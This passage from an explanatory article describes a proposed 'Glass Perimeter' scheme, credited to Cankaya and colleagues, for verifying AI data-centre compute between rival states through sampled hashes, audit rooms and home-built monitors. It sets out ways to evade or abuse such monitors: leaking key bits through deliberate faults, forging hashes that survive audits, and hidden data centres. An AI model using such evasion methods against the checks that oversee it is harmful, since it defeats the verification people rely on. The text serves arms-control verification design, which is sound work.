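The verifier can later demand the data behind a random selection of hashes. The prover delivers the data to a closed audit room in its own building, where each side has a trusted computer. Both computers rerun the work and check it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if their results match, and any mismatch leads to an investigation.

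If the verifier's chips can send out only hashes that the prover has already calculated, they can leak very little. The prover can therefore assume that every one of them is built to leak secrets, which solves the problem that sampling can't. Even if a dishonest packager in the verifier's country could add anything to a chip, the prover would need to control only where the data could go and wouldn't have to check the inside of the package.

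The verifier's computer could still leak a small amount of information from the audit room by giving a wrong answer on purpose, which would block the verdict and so send one bit. The draft recommends an agreed limit on such faults. The limit would have to be strict, because the choice of which verdict to block also carries information. If the computer could block any one of 1,000 verdicts, that choice would reveal about 10 bits. Stealing a 256-bit key would then take roughly 26 faults, so a limit of ten a year would protect the key for less than three years. Changing the keys often, or hiding the order of the audits from the verifier, would reduce the risk.

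The scheme also protects the prover better against theft than against sabotage. A device that only receives a copy of the light can't interrupt the traffic. But Cankaya and colleagues' proposed gateway also has a part that sits directly on the link and rewrites the packet fields in which someone could hide a message. If that part failed, it could cut the data centre's connection, so the prover would want to control it or keep a spare. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

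#### What home assembly contributes

Home assembly matters more in the Glass Perimeter than in the other arrangements because the verifier relies entirely on its own chip. The United States and China should therefore each use their own plants to package the monitors they send to the other's data centres.

Under Cankaya's rule, the verifier also has to make the silicon at home, and it has to protect its monitor after delivery. A prover with access could open the monitor, but if it switched the monitor off, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The prover would have to make the monitor produce false hashes that survived later audits, and it could first practise in secret on copies of the equipment. The draft therefore relies on continuous physical monitoring and occasional inspections, which would include checking who made each device.

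The speed of the links being sampled limits which states could take part. To receive a fast optical signal, the verifier's device needs a complicated signal processor that turns changes in the light into bits. According to the draft, securing the supply chain of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust them. A state that could make only slow wire-bond chips would have to sample slower links or trust someone else's receiver.

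The scheme also covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. A reader commenting on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's draft, argues that the parties would still need a trusted way to track AI chips, because a government and its companies could build a secret data centre with no monitors. The reply calls this problem very important but outside the proposal's scope, and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical.
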